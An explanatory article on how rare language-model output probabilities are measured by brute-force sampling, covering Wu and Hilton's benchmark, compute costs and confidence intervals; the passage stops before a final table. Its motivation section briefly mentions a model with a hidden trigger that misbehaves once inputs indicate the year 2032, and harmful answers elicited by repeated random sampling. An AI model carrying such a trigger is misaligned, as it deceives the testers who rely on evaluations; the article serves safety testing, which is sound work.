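# Reference probabilities for rare language model outputs: how they are measured by brute-force sampling and how far they can be trusted

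## What a reference probability is and why rare outputs need one

A language model is a program that continues text, and some of its possible continuations are extremely rare. A reference probability is a measured value for how often one such output occurs. Researchers treat it as correct when they check a method that estimates the same number with less computation. The standard way to measure it is brute-force sampling, in which researchers run the model on a very large number of independent random draws, count the runs in which the output appears, and divide by the total number of runs. Statisticians call this naive or direct Monte Carlo.

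Tests are much smaller than deployments, so they can miss rare outputs that users will later see. An output with a probability of one in a billion ($10^{-9}$) has about one chance in 15,000 of appearing even once in a test of 65,000 runs. In a billion uses, it appears once on average. More than a billion people now use ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). By mid-2025 they were already sending it more than 2.5 billion messages a day, according to the United Nations University article *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. At that rate, a failure that strikes one message in a billion would have occurred two or three times a day.

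Researchers give two main reasons for caring about such events. The first is that a system may run on far more inputs in deployment than in training, so developers cannot rely on training to make a catastrophic behaviour rare enough (Wu and Hilton, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, 2024). *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that looks safe in a small beta test but then reveals dangerous information somewhere among billions of requests. The second reason is that inputs change. A trigger that almost never appears in testing can become common because an attacker searches for it or because circumstances change. In the talk *Low probability estimation* (2025), Hilton gave the extreme case of a model that behaves normally until its inputs indicate that the year is 2032. Someone in the audience asked why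 a probability measured on ordinary inputs should be any guide to hostile ones. Hilton answered that testers have to come up with plausible situations anyway, as they do when they train a model on inputs that provoke failures, and that they can randomise the details until at least some of the inputs are convincing. The value of the estimate then depends heavily on which inputs the testers choose.

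### How a model produces an output

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list called the vocabulary. The small models in Wu and Hilton's experiments have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. For any input text, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Tokens with higher logits are more likely to come next. This computation is called a forward pass.

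A decoding rule then picks a token. Argmax decoding, also called greedy decoding or sampling at temperature 0, always takes the token with the highest logit, so the same input gives the same output every time. Random decoding first converts the logits into probabilities and then draws a token according to them. At the standard setting, temperature 1, a token $i$ with logit $z_i$ has probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

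where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. To write a longer response, the program appends the new token to the text and runs the model again, so a response of 200 tokens takes about 200 forward passes. One complete response drawn in this way is a rollout.

How often a rare output appears depends on the decoding rule. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the vocabulary has only three tokens, and after "The sky is" the logits are 5 for "blue", 4 for "grey" and −15 for "sofa". Random decoding gives "blue" 73% of the time, "grey" 27% of the time and "sofa" about 1.5 times in a billion. Argmax decoding always gives "blue" on this input. It can produce "sofa" only on a different input, where "sofa" has the highest logit.

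### Random inputs and random outputs

Research on rare outputs divides along the same line. Wu and Hilton fix the decoding and let the input vary. They call their task low probability estimation, and they define it with a model $M$ that turns an input $x$ into an output $M(x)$, a distribution $D$ from which to draw inputs, and a yes-or-no test $C$ that equals 1 when the output has the property of interest. The target is

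$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\,[\,C(M(x)) = 1\,]$$

or in words, the chance that an input drawn from $D$ leads to an output with that property. A phone keyboard that always offers the single top-scoring next word is an everyday case. The same typed text always brings up the same suggestion, so all the chance lies in what people type, and the probability in question might be the share of messages after which the keyboard suggests a slur.

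The test $C$ can be elaborate. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a summary from the Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did this work, mentions a "catastrophe detector" that recognises any proposed action that would cause large-scale harm. Wu and Hilton suggest that even "the model writes buggy code" can become a formal event: give the output to a second model, GPT-4, ask whether the code contains bugs, and check whether the reply ends with YES. Their own experiments use something much simpler, namely whether the next token is one particular token $t$. Writing $M_i(x)$ for the logit of token $i$, the probability becomes

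$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\,[\,M_t(x) > M_i(x) \text{ for all } i \neq t\,]$$

and a single forward pass settles each draw.

Other researchers fix the input and let the output vary. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, study

$$\Pr_{y \sim p(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,\Phi(y) = 1\,]$$

where $x$ is one prompt, $p(\cdot \mid x)$ is the distribution of responses that random decoding gives to it, $y$ is a response drawn from that distribution, and $\Phi$ is again a yes-or-no test. Here the everyday case is one medical question, typed into a chatbot in exactly the same words over and over, and the probability that an answer recommends a lethal dose. The probability of any one response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the text before it, as Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*,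 set out. Any particular long response is therefore very improbable. Fifty tokens at even odds each already give about $10^{-15}$. The event takes in every response that passes the test, and its probability is the sum of theirs.

A test that uses only argmax decoding can miss this risk almost entirely. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B and used an automatic judge to grade the answers. With argmax decoding, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer. With 10,000 random responses to each request, 74.0% got at least one. A judge that wrongly flags one answer in 10,000 could produce most of that rise. But the same judge flagged only 17.9% of the requests for Olmo-3-7B, so if it errs about equally often on both models, its errors explain only a small part of the rise.

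Mathematically the two problems are one. A computer draws random tokens with the help of a string of random bits, and Hilton remarked that one can simply count those bits as part of the input, which makes the model deterministic again. It is also possible to average over both kinds of chance:

$$\Pr[\text{event}] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\Pr(\text{event} \mid x)\big]$$

Jones and colleagues call the inner term a query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the query produces the behaviour. Under argmax decoding, this probability is either 0 or 1 for each input, and the formula reduces to Wu and Hilton's.

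The distinction still matters in practice because an overall figure of $10^{-9}$ could mean that one input in a billion causes the failure every time, or that every input has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing it. Only in the first case could an attacker learn an input that repeats the failure at will. A value for one prompt also does not carry over to similar prompts. Angell and colleagues found that non-adversarial rewording can shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

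### Why counting fails

Brute-force sampling estimates an event's probability as $k/n$, where $n$ is the number of samples and $k$, the hit count, is the number of samples in which the event occurs. Wu and Hilton allowed each low-compute method $2^{16}$, or 65,536, model calls. With that many samples, brute-force sampling can return only 0, 1/65,536, 2/65,536, and so on.

| True probability | Average hits in 65,536 samples | Chance of at least one hit | Average occurrences in 2.5 billion uses |
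|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-3}$ | 66 | near certain | 2.5 million |
| $10^{-5}$ | 0.66 | 48% | 25,000 |
| $10^{-7}$ | 0.0066 | 1 in 150 | 250 |
| $10^{-9}$ | 0.000066 | 1 in 15,000 | 2.5 |

When an output's probability is far below $1/n$, the estimate from $n$ samples is nearly always zero, which gives little more than a rough upper bound. For example, Wu and Hilton note that $10^{-10}$ and $10^{-20}$ look the same. At ChatGPT's volume in 2025, an event with probability $10^{-10}$ would occur about every four days, and one with probability $10^{-20}$ about once in a hundred million years. The estimate is also wrong if a rare event happens to appear. If an event with probability $10^{-9}$ appears once in 65,536 samples, the estimate is about 15,000 times too high.

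Researchers are therefore interested in estimators that get more information from each run. Importance sampling draws from a different distribution, in which the event is common, and reweights each draw to correct for the change. Activation extrapolation fits a distribution to the model's internal values or logits and estimates the rare probability from its tail. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more recent method, which shifts sampling towards partial responses that look likely to reach the event.

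A wrong estimate can look just like a right one. Yang and colleagues explain how this happens with importance sampling. If the new distribution seldom produces some of the responses that make up the event, the sample will usually miss them. The remaining hits may agree well with one another, but the estimate comes out too low. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that an extrapolation method overestimates probabilities, most of all for the rarest events. The method treats two components of the model's internal values as independent. They found the bias by plotting the method's estimates against reference values. Running the method again would not have exposed it, because every run relies on the same assumption.

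The check therefore has to come from a procedure that does not share the estimator's assumptions. Counting hits works because it assumes nothing about where the hits lie, but it takes a lot of compute. Wu and Hilton used $2^{32}$ samples, about 4.3 billion, for each combination of model and input distribution, which is 65,536 times the budget of the methods under test. Hilton said that the team could do this once because it was a toy problem.

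Researchers don't need an estimator when they can measure a probability by brute-force sampling, but they can use those cases to check the estimator before applying it where sampling is infeasible. This assumes that the estimator behaves in much the same way on larger models and more realistic events. Parulekar and Liu tested their method on models of one to four layers, and they say this assumption is untested for it at modern scale.

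### Why "ground truth" is a loose name

The big run gives an estimate, though many papers call it the "ground truth". The exact probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the inputs, or all the responses, that count as hits, and there are too many to add up. Yang and colleagues count about $10^{47}$ possible ten-token responses for GPT-2 Small, an old, small model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

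Parulekar and Liu stress that the brute-force value is itself an estimate from a finite sample. An event with a true probability of $10^{-9}$ produces about four hits in $2^{32}$ samples. A second run of the same size could easily produce two or seven, which would change the estimate to 0.5 or 1.6 in a billion. At $10^{-5}$ the same run produces about 43,000 hits, so calling the result the "truth" does little harm. "Reference probability", a term that Yang and colleagues also use, fits both cases because it means only that other estimates are to be compared with this one. Even the exact sum would hold for only one model, one input distribution or prompt, and one definition of the event, and Hilton grants that defining the catastrophe is a separate problem.

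## Choosing the event and running the samples

Wu and Hilton measured reference probabilities by counting, so they needed events that were rare but still frequent enough to count, and models small enough to run billions of times. These two needs explain most of the choices in their benchmark, including the ones that make it unrealistic.

### The models and the inputs

The benchmark uses three small language models, with one, two and four layers, that Neel Nanda trained for research into how such models work internally. They are transformers, the standard design for language models. A transformer represents each input token as a list of numbers, and each layer moves information between the lists and updates them. In these models, each list has 512 numbers (the model's width). After the final layer, the model multiplies the list at the last position of the input by a large matrix to get the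 scores, called logits (Wu, 2025, *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*).

The three models share their width, their vocabulary and their training text, a mix of web pages and Python code. They differ mainly in depth, so Wu and Hilton could see how each estimator performs as a model gets deeper. The range of depths is narrow, though, compared with modern transformers, which can have over a hundred layers.

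Wu and Hilton ran each model on eight input distributions. Each distribution has a fixed length $k$ and, for every position, a set of allowed tokens with their probabilities. A program builds an input by drawing a token for each position without regard to the others, so the probability of a whole input $x$ is a simple product:

$$p(x) = p_1(x_1)\,p_2(x_2)\cdots p_k(x_k)$$

The hex distribution produces 33-token strings of the digits 0–9 and the letters a–f. The tokens appear as often as they would in long random hexadecimal strings, and a typical input starts "aa5acbf6aad4". The English distribution produces 26-token strings of words, word fragments and punctuation, weighted by how common they are in English text. Each token is drawn independently, so the strings have no grammar. One example contains "is invent School not found from cm an in one to shooting".

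The icl distribution, named after in-context learning (a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its input), has more structure. Each input has 29 tokens and follows a template that might begin "A for American R for Return C for crack". The initial letters spell ARCTHEORY, and each word is a random token that starts with the right letter. The input ends with one more random letter and "for", leaving the model to supply the next word. Of the other five distributions, three imitate Python code in different ways, one imitates English in capital letters, and one imitates Spanish.

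Brute-force sampling does not require independent tokens. It would work equally well if a second language model wrote the inputs, although running that model would take more compute. Wu and Hilton chose independent tokens to suit the estimators. One of their two importance sampling methods is defined only for such inputs, and the other is much easier to program for them. Importance sampling also requires the probability of each input under the original distribution, which the product above gives directly. The drawback is that most of the inputs look like nothing a user would type.

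Wu and Hilton developed their estimators on four of the distributions, including hex. They tested the estimators on the other four, which include english and icl, only after finalizing them. This guards against tuning the methods to the test cases.

### One token, one pass and every target at once

The target event, that one particular token gets the highest logit, suits brute force for several reasons.

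The event needs no judge. A program finds the largest of 48,262 numbers, which leaves no doubt about whether a sample is a hit. Among 4.3 billion samples, a judge that wrongly flagged one output in 10,000 would report about 430,000 false hits, while an event with a probability of $10^{-9}$ would produce only about four real ones.

Each sample also takes only a single forward pass. A full response would take hundreds of passes, and the program could check for a hit only at the end.

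The biggest saving comes from counting every token in the same run. Exactly one token comes first on each input (leaving aside exact ties), so every forward pass is a sample for all 48,262 possible targets. The program needs only a list of 48,262 tallies:

1. Draw an input from the distribution.
2. Run the model and find the token with the highest logit.
3. Add one to that token's tally.

After $2^{32}$ rounds, the tally $k_t$ of each token $t$ gives its reference probability:

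$$\hat{p}_t = \frac{k_t}{2^{32}}, \qquad \sum_t k_t = 2^{32}$$

Wu plots the resulting curve for each model and distribution, with the tokens sorted from most to least probable. The curves leave out tokens that never came first, since they have no reference value.

Wu and Hilton made such a run for each of the 24 combinations of model and distribution, about $10^{11}$ forward passes in all. A token with a true probability of $10^{-9}$ has only a 1.4% chance of never coming first in a run of this size.

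However, reliably estimating a small probability takes orders of magnitude more samples than seeing the event once. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) deals with one such probability, the chance that a model reproduces a passage of its training data almost word for word. Sampling could also measure this chance, given enough samples. The need for more samples is also why Wu and Hilton's smallest reference probabilities are their least precise.

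Wu and Hilton acknowledge that this convenient choice makes the event less like the failures people worry about, which involve long responses or a series of actions in the outside world. A developer worried about one particular token could block it with a simple filter.

### Which tokens become targets

The run gives far more values than the benchmark uses. For each pair of model and distribution, Wu and Hilton picked 256 tokens at random from those with a reference probability between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. A token was eligible if it came first between 5 and 42,949 times, since coming first four times gives a measured probability of $9.3 \times 10^{-10}$, just below the range.

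Hex was the exception, with only 159 tokens in the range on the 2-layer model and 135 on the 4-layer model, so Wu and Hilton used all of them. A likely reason is that the deeper models recognise a hexadecimal string and nearly always continue it with more of the same, so few other tokens ever rank first. With these two smaller sets, the benchmark has 5,926 targets.

The rule uses the measured probability because the true one is unknown. A token whose true probability is below $10^{-9}$ can still be included if it happens to appear more often than expected in the samples, and this biases the references near the lower limit.

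Wu and Hilton also used more common tokens to tune the importance sampling methods, which have a setting that controls how strongly they favour inputs likely to produce the target. For each method, model and distribution, they tried nine values of this setting and kept the one that did best on 100 tokens with reference probabilities between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-3}$. The tuning therefore relied on known probabilities, but not on those of the test targets.

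Other researchers can reuse a finished set of references. In 2026, Parulekar and Liu tested their own estimator without repeating the big run, using the same models, distributions and reference values, and the same rule for picking 256 targets. Sharing fixed references also means that everyone is scored against the same numbers. The organisers of a contest on small neural networks do this for their leaderboard, according to AIcrowd's *ground truth*, a page of the contest's documentation. Entrants who test without the official data get new networks and new references, by default from 2.56 million forward passes, and their scores change slightly from run to run.

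### The budget for the estimators

Wu and Hilton give two reasons for setting the estimators' budget at about $2^{16}$ model calls per target, 65,536 times fewer than the reference run.

The first is that ordinary sampling should fail. Since the budget of 65,536 samples is less than $10^5$, Wu and Hilton say that sampling would almost never give a positive estimate for the chosen targets. This is slightly too strong at the very top of the probability range, where the chance of a hit is still 48%. That chance drops to 6% for a target with probability $10^{-6}$ and keeps falling in proportion to the probability. If the targets are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, sampling would find about 6% of them.

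The second reason is that a better method should still have a chance of working. One of the estimators, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), records the model's final internal state for each of $n$ inputs and splits each state into two parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, which turns $n$ real states into $n^2$ artificial ones. With $n = 2^{16}$, this gives $2^{32}$ artificial states, as many as there are samples in the reference run. Even an event with a probability of $10^{-9}$ should occur a few times among them, provided that the two parts are independent.

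The budgets are only roughly equal. Both importance sampling methods also need backward passes, which compute how a change in the input would affect the target's logit, and a backward pass typically takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass. Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling also draws and discards 32,768 additional warm-up samples.

A bigger difference is that QLD uses the same 65,536 forward passes for all 256 targets of a pair, whereas the importance sampling methods need new samples for each one. Over 256 targets they use at least $2^{24}$ samples, about 17 million, so the reference run is only 256 times larger. To estimate the probability of every token in the vocabulary with the same number of samples per target, importance sampling would need about 3.2 billion forward passes, plus backward passes. Brute force needs 4.3 billion forward passes and no backward ones. The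 advantage of importance sampling in this benchmark therefore depends on wanting only a few targets. That is reasonable, since a safety tester usually has a particular failure in mind, but the factor of 65,536 overstates the saving for anyone with many targets.

### What the big run costs

Wu and Hilton do not report how long the reference run took, but we can estimate from the size of the models how many floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications) it required. A forward pass takes about two operations per weight for each token, one multiplication and one addition.

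A standard transformer layer of width $d$ has about $12d^2$ weights, or 3.1 million at a width of 512. The matrix that produces the logits has $48{,}262 \times 512$ weights, about 24.7 million, and the model needs it only once, at the last position. Another matrix of the same size turns the input tokens into lists of numbers, but this is a matter of looking up rows and takes almost no arithmetic. For a model with $L$ layers, an input of $k$ tokens and a vocabulary of size $V$, one pass therefore takes about

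$$2\,(12\,L\,d^2\,k + V d)$$

operations. This ignores the work of comparing positions with one another, which adds about 1% for inputs this short. The count of weights agrees with the published model. By this reckoning the 4-layer model has about 62 million weights, and the file in Nanda, in *GELU_4L512W_C4_Code*, the model's download page, takes up 254 megabytes, enough for about 63 million numbers of 32 bits each.

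On a hex input of 33 tokens, the 4-layer model needs about 880 million operations. We assume that one accelerator, a chip built for this kind of arithmetic, sustains $10^{14}$ operations per second. This is well below the peak speed of current data-centre chips, because small models tend to leave much of the chip idle. The last row of the table applies the same rule to a model with 7 billion weights that writes 500-token responses, at two operations per weight per token.

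| Job | Operations per sample | Operations for $2^{32}$ samples | Time on one accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-layer model, hex | $2.6 \times 10^8$ | $1.1 \times 10^{18}$ | 3 hours |
| 2-layer model, hex | $4.6 \times 10^8$ | $2.0 \times 10^{18}$ | 5.5 hours |
| 4-layer model, hex | $8.8 \times 10^8$ | $3.8 \times 10^{18}$ | 10.5 hours |
| All 24 pairs | varies | $5.0 \times 10^{19}$ | 6 days |
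| 7-billion-weight model, one prompt | $7.0 \times 10^{12}$ | $3.0 \times 10^{22}$ | 9.5 years |

At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, the references for all 24 pairs would cost about $400. The real cost could easily be several times higher. For example, a program that computes the logits at every position instead of only the last would take about three weeks. A small research group could afford even that. At the same speed, an estimator's budget of $2^{16}$ forward passes takes less than a second.

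For the larger model, the same number of samples takes about 84,000 accelerator-hours, or $250,000 at the same price. This is more than a third of the computation needed to train such a model on 2 trillion tokens. The estimate is optimistic because it leaves out the prompt and assumes that the chip loses no efficiency when the model writes one token at a time, which is realistic only if the model writes a great many responses in parallel. If a judge of the same size has to read every response, the cost roughly doubles.

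A company with 10,000 accelerators could still finish the run on the larger model in a working day, but it would get only the probability of one behaviour on one prompt. The run on the 4-layer model with hex inputs gives 135 usable references in 10.5 hours. Each reference value for the larger model takes about a million times more accelerator time. Several judges could look for different behaviours in the same responses, but each new prompt needs a new run. Covering the 313 harmful requests that Angell and colleagues put to Llama-3.1-8B would take about 3,000 accelerator-years.

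Researchers who want references for full responses therefore use far fewer samples. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts*, for example, uses 100,000 rollouts to estimate the reference probability that the model Qwen 3 4B complies with a request. At 500 tokens each, these rollouts would take about an hour on the same accelerator. An event with a probability of $10^{-5}$ would appear in them once on average, and one with a probability of $10^{-9}$ would almost certainly not appear.

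## How many samples a reference needs

The accuracy of a brute-force reference depends on the number of hits, and only indirectly on the number of samples. An event that turns up a thousand times in a million samples gives a much better estimate than one that turns up five times in four billion.

### Where the error comes from

Suppose an event has a true probability of $q$, and a program draws $M$ independent samples. Each sample scores 1 if the event occurs (a hit) and 0 otherwise. The score has mean $q$ and variance (the average squared distance from the mean) $q(1-q)$. Variances of independent samples add up, so the hit count $K$ has mean $Mq$ and variance $Mq(1-q)$. $K$ follows the binomial distribution, like the number of heads in $M$ tosses of a heavily biased coin.

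The estimate is $K/M$. Its relative standard error is the standard deviation of $K$, which is the square root of the variance, divided by the mean:

$$\frac{\sqrt{Mq(1-q)}}{Mq} = \sqrt{\frac{1-q}{Mq}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{Mq}}$$

The last step leaves out the factor $1-q$, which changes the result by only five parts in a million even at $q = 10^{-5}$. For events this rare, the binomial distribution is also almost identical to the simpler Poisson distribution, which depends only on the mean $\lambda = Mq$:

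$$\Pr[K = k] = \frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^k}{k!}$$

This means that five hits in $2^{32}$ samples are about as uncertain, in relative terms, as five hits in 5,000.

The benchmark's target probabilities span four orders of magnitude, so researchers often compare them on a logarithmic scale. If an estimate is off by a small fraction $\varepsilon$, its natural logarithm is off by about $\varepsilon$, because $\ln(1+\varepsilon) \approx \varepsilon$. Dividing by $\ln 10 \approx 2.303$ converts this to a base-10 logarithm:

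$$\mathrm{sd}(\log_{10} \hat{q}) \approx \frac{1}{\ln 10\,\sqrt{Mq}}$$

The table applies both formulas to a run of $2^{32}$ samples. Parulekar and Liu report the same hits and relative errors for the three smallest probabilities.

| True probability | Average hits | Relative standard error | Standard deviation of $\log_{10}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-9}$ | 4.29 | 48% | 0.21 |
| $10^{-8}$ | 42.9 | 15% | 0.066 |
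| $10^{-7}$ | 429 | 4.8% | 0.021 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 4,295 | 1.5% | 0.0066 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 42,950 | 0.5% | 0.0021 |

A deviation of 0.21 on the logarithmic scale corresponds to a factor of about 1.6. The 0.21 is approximate because $\ln(1+\varepsilon) \approx \varepsilon$ is inaccurate for errors near 50%, and because a run without hits gives an estimate of zero, which has no logarithm. Calculating the deviation directly from the Poisson probabilities, excluding runs without hits, gives 0.23.

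### Error bars for a handful of hits

The common practice of reporting an estimate plus or minus one or two standard errors is misleading when there are few hits. The true mean $\lambda$ is unknown, so the calculation uses the observed count $k$ instead, which gives a standard error of $\sqrt{k}$ hits. A run that happens to find too few hits then produces an estimate that is too low and an error bar that is too short. With no hits, the result is zero plus or minus zero.

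For example, an event with a true probability of $7 \times 10^{-10}$ produces 3.01 hits on average. The usual 95% interval for this mean, given $k$ hits, is $k \pm 1.96\sqrt{k}$. With one hit it ends at 2.96, just below the true mean, and with no hits it has no width. Since 20% of runs give zero or one hit, the "95%" interval contains the true value only about 80% of the time. In nearly all the misses, the whole interval is below the true value, which is the more dangerous error in a safety test.

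*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against such error bars in tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. Under the central limit theorem (CLT), the average of many independent samples approximately follows a bell curve. For a rare event, the bell curve is a good approximation only when there are many hits, even in a run of four billion samples. The paper also found that bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed data, perform poorly. In a run without hits, for example, every resample contains only zeros, so the interval has zero width.

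A better interval comes from the Poisson probabilities themselves. Its lower end is the mean $\lambda_L$ at which $k$ or more hits would have a 2.5% chance, and its upper end is the mean $\lambda_U$ at which $k$ or fewer hits would have a 2.5% chance:

$$\sum_{j=k}^{\infty} \frac{e^{-\lambda_L}\lambda_L^j}{j!} = 0.025, \qquad \sum_{j=0}^{k} \frac{e^{-\lambda_U}\lambda_U^j}{j!} = 0.025$$

Dividing both ends by $M$ turns them into probabilities. For five hits, the smallest count in the benchmark, the ends are 1.62 and 11.67. In a run of $2^{32}$ samples, the interval runs from $3.8 \times 10^{-10}$ to $2.7 \times 10^{-9}$ around an estimate of $1.2 \times 10^{-9}$. The usual formula gives $1.4 \times 10^{-10}$ to $2.2 \times 10^{-9}$, which is too low at both ends.

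| Hits in $2^{32}$ samples | Estimate | Exact 95% interval | Upper end divided by lower end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.3 \times 10^{-10}$ | $5.9 \times 10^{-12}$ to $1.3 \times 10^{-9}$ | 220 |
| 5 | $1.2 \times 10^{-9}$ | $3.8 \times 10^{-10}$ to $2.7 \times 10^{-9}$ | 7.2 |
| 10 | $2.3 \times 10^{-9}$ | $1.1 \times 10^{-9}$ to $4.3 \times 10^{-9}$ | 3.8 |
| 20 | $4.7 \times 10^{-9}$ | $2.8 \times 10^{-9}$ to $7.2 \times 10^{-9}$ | 2.5 |
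| 50 | $1.2 \times 10^{-8}$ | $8.6 \times 10^{-9}$ to $1.5 \times 10^{-8}$ | 1.8 |
| 100 | $2.3 \times 10^{-8}$ | $1.9 \times 10^{-8}$ to $2.8 \times 10^{-8}$ | 1.5 |

Statisticians call this interval exact because it contains the true value at least 95% of the time, whatever that value is, but it is often wider than necessary. For the event with a probability of $7 \times 10^{-10}$, it contains the true value 99% of the time. Even so, in a benchmark with 5,926 targets, up to about 300 true values could lie outside their intervals. There may be slightly more near the lower limit, where the selection rule favours counts that are high by chance.

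### Runs without a hit

A run without hits still gives an upper bound. The chance that all $M$ samples miss is

$$(1-q)^M \approx e^{-Mq}$$

With $q = 10^{-9}$ and $M = 2^{32}$, this gives the earlier figure of 1.4%. To get a 95% confidence upper bound, we set the chance to 5% and solve for $q$, which gives $q = \ln 20 / M \approx 3/M$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A token that never comes first in $2^{32}$ samples therefore probably has a probability below $7 \times 10^{-10}$.

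By the same rule, a behaviour that never appears in a smaller run of 100,000 responses could still have a probability as high as $3 \times 10^{-5}$. At 2.5 billion messages a day, that would be 75,000 occurrences a day.

### Planning a run

The error formula also works in reverse. A relative standard error of $\varepsilon$ requires about $1/\varepsilon^2$ hits, so the number of samples is

$$M \approx \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2 q}$$

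| Relative standard error | Hits needed | Samples at $10^{-5}$ | Samples at $10^{-7}$ | Samples at $10^{-9}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | $4 \times 10^5$ | $4 \times 10^7$ | $4 \times 10^9$ |
| 20% | 25 | $2.5 \times 10^6$ | $2.5 \times 10^8$ | $2.5 \times 10^{10}$ |
| 10% | 100 | $10^7$ | $10^9$ | $10^{11}$ |
| 5% | 400 | $4 \times 10^7$ | $4 \times 10^9$ | $4 \times 10^{11}$ |
| 1% | 10,000 | $10^9$ | $10^{11}$ | $10^{13}$ |

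An event ten times rarer needs ten times as many samples, and halving the error takes four times as many. Yang and colleagues also arrive at $10^{11}$ samples for a 10% error on a probability of $10^{-9}$. That is about as many forward passes as Wu and Hilton's 24 reference runs used in total. Drawing that many samples from the 7-billion-weight model in the earlier estimate would take about 220 accelerator-years for one behaviour on one prompt. For some events, however, a model's own token probabilities give the same accuracy with far fewer samples.

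With a standard error of 10%, the estimate will be more than 10% away from the true probability in about a third of runs. For the estimate to be within 10% in 95% of runs, 1.96 standard errors must be at most 10%, which takes $(1.96/0.1)^2 \approx 384$ hits.

The requirement is higher still if all the references in a set must be accurate at once. One solution is to divide the permitted 5% chance of failure equally among the targets, in which case each of 256 targets needs about 1,400 hits. *Stopping rules for Monte Carlo methods* (Wu and Kawai, 2025) describes a more efficient rule, which estimates each target's chance of failure during the run and stops when the total falls below 5%. In experiments with simulated queues, runs were 13–40% shorter than with equal division. The rule should also help with token counts, because the estimates for common tokens have almost no chance of failing,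 which leaves nearly the whole 5% for the rare ones.

### Fixing the samples or fixing the hits

The number of samples needed depends on the probability that the run is meant to measure, so researchers can't calculate it exactly beforehand. They can either fix the number of samples and accept whatever accuracy results, or keep sampling until they have a fixed number of hits.

Wu and Hilton fixed the number of samples, and so did Yang and colleagues. One event Yang and colleagues measured is a response receiving a profanity score above 0.999 from a simple classifier. They drew 512,000 responses in each setting. In one setting, the event had a probability of $1.44 \times 10^{-3}$ with a relative standard error of 3.7%. In another, the probability was $6.25 \times 10^{-5}$ and the relative standard error was 17.7%. These probabilities correspond to 737 and 32 hits, and the errors match $1/\sqrt{737}$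 and $1/\sqrt{32}$.

Sampling until a fixed number of hits, $r$, is called inverse binomial sampling. Haldane first discussed it in 1945, according to Mendo and Hernando (2008), in *Estimation of a probability with optimum guaranteed confidence in inverse binomial sampling*. Now the number of samples, $N$, is random, with an average of $r/q$. The estimate is

$$\hat{q} = \frac{r-1}{N-1}$$

When sampling stops at $r \geq 3$ hits, the estimator's mean squared relative error is below $1/(r-2)$ for every event probability $q$. Stopping at 102 hits therefore gives a relative standard error below 10%, whether the event has a probability of $10^{-3}$ or $10^{-9}$.

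Subtracting 1 corrects for such a run always ending on a hit. Without the correction, $r/N$ is too high on average, by about 25% for $r = 5$ and 1% for $r = 100$. The bias is far larger when someone runs a model until the first failure and reports "one in $N$". For an event with a probability of $10^{-9}$, the average of $1/N$ is then about 21 times the true value.

Fixing the hits also makes it possible to guarantee a relative error without knowing anything about $q$. A fixed number of samples cannot do this, because the event might always be too rare for it. As *Tight relative estimation in the mean of Bernoulli random variables* (2022) explains, a random number of samples can provide the guarantee. *Probability Estimation with Truncated Inverse Binomial Sampling* (2019) gives an explicit rule. To keep the relative error below $\beta$ with a probability of at least $1-\delta$, stop as soon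 as the number of hits exceeds

$$\frac{(1+\beta)\ln(2/\delta)}{(1+\beta)\ln(1+\beta)-\beta}$$

and divide the hits by the samples. For an error below 10% with 95% confidence, this means 839 hits. That is more than twice the 384 from the bell-curve calculation, because the rule relies on a cautious inequality instead of an approximation. Huber (2013), in *An unbiased estimate for the probability of heads on a coin*, closes most of this gap. His estimate has a relative error whose distribution is the same for every $q$, and on average it needs at most one more sample than the bell-curve calculation would require.

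A rough reference needs far fewer hits. Mendo and Hernando show that 17 hits are enough to guarantee, with 90% confidence, an estimate within a factor of 1.5 of the true value. They also prove that no estimator that stops at a fixed number of hits can guarantee this with fewer. For an event with probability $10^{-9}$, 17 hits take 17 billion samples on average, four times the size of the benchmark's runs.

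Rules for absolute error are of no use here. One rule reviewed by Wu and Kawai guarantees an absolute error below $\varepsilon$ after $\ln(2/\delta)/(2\varepsilon^2)$ samples. For an event with a probability of $10^{-9}$, a 10% error is an absolute error of $10^{-10}$, so the rule requires $1.8 \times 10^{20}$ samples, almost 500 million times as many as the bell-curve calculation. It requires so many because it has to work for every possible probability, including those near one half, where the count varies most.

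If the number of hits is fixed, nobody knows in advance how long the run will take. A hundred hits take about 10 million samples at a probability of $10^{-5}$ and 100 billion at $10^{-9}$, and if the event is impossible, the run never ends. In practice, the run needs an upper limit on the number of samples.

For one behaviour on one prompt, it makes sense to stop after a fixed number of hits, or at such a limit if that comes first, because fairly common events then take no more samples than they need. This makes less sense for Wu and Hilton's benchmark, where a single run covers every token. The run would have to continue until the rarest target had enough hits, and by then most of the others would have far more than they needed. A fixed number of samples is simpler and gives every token an unbiased estimate.

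### How much of the benchmark rests on few hits

Parulekar and Liu sorted the benchmark's 5,926 targets by hit count. The table shows their figures summed over the three models. The last column gives the error at the lowest count in each row, calculated with the observed count in place of the unknown mean.

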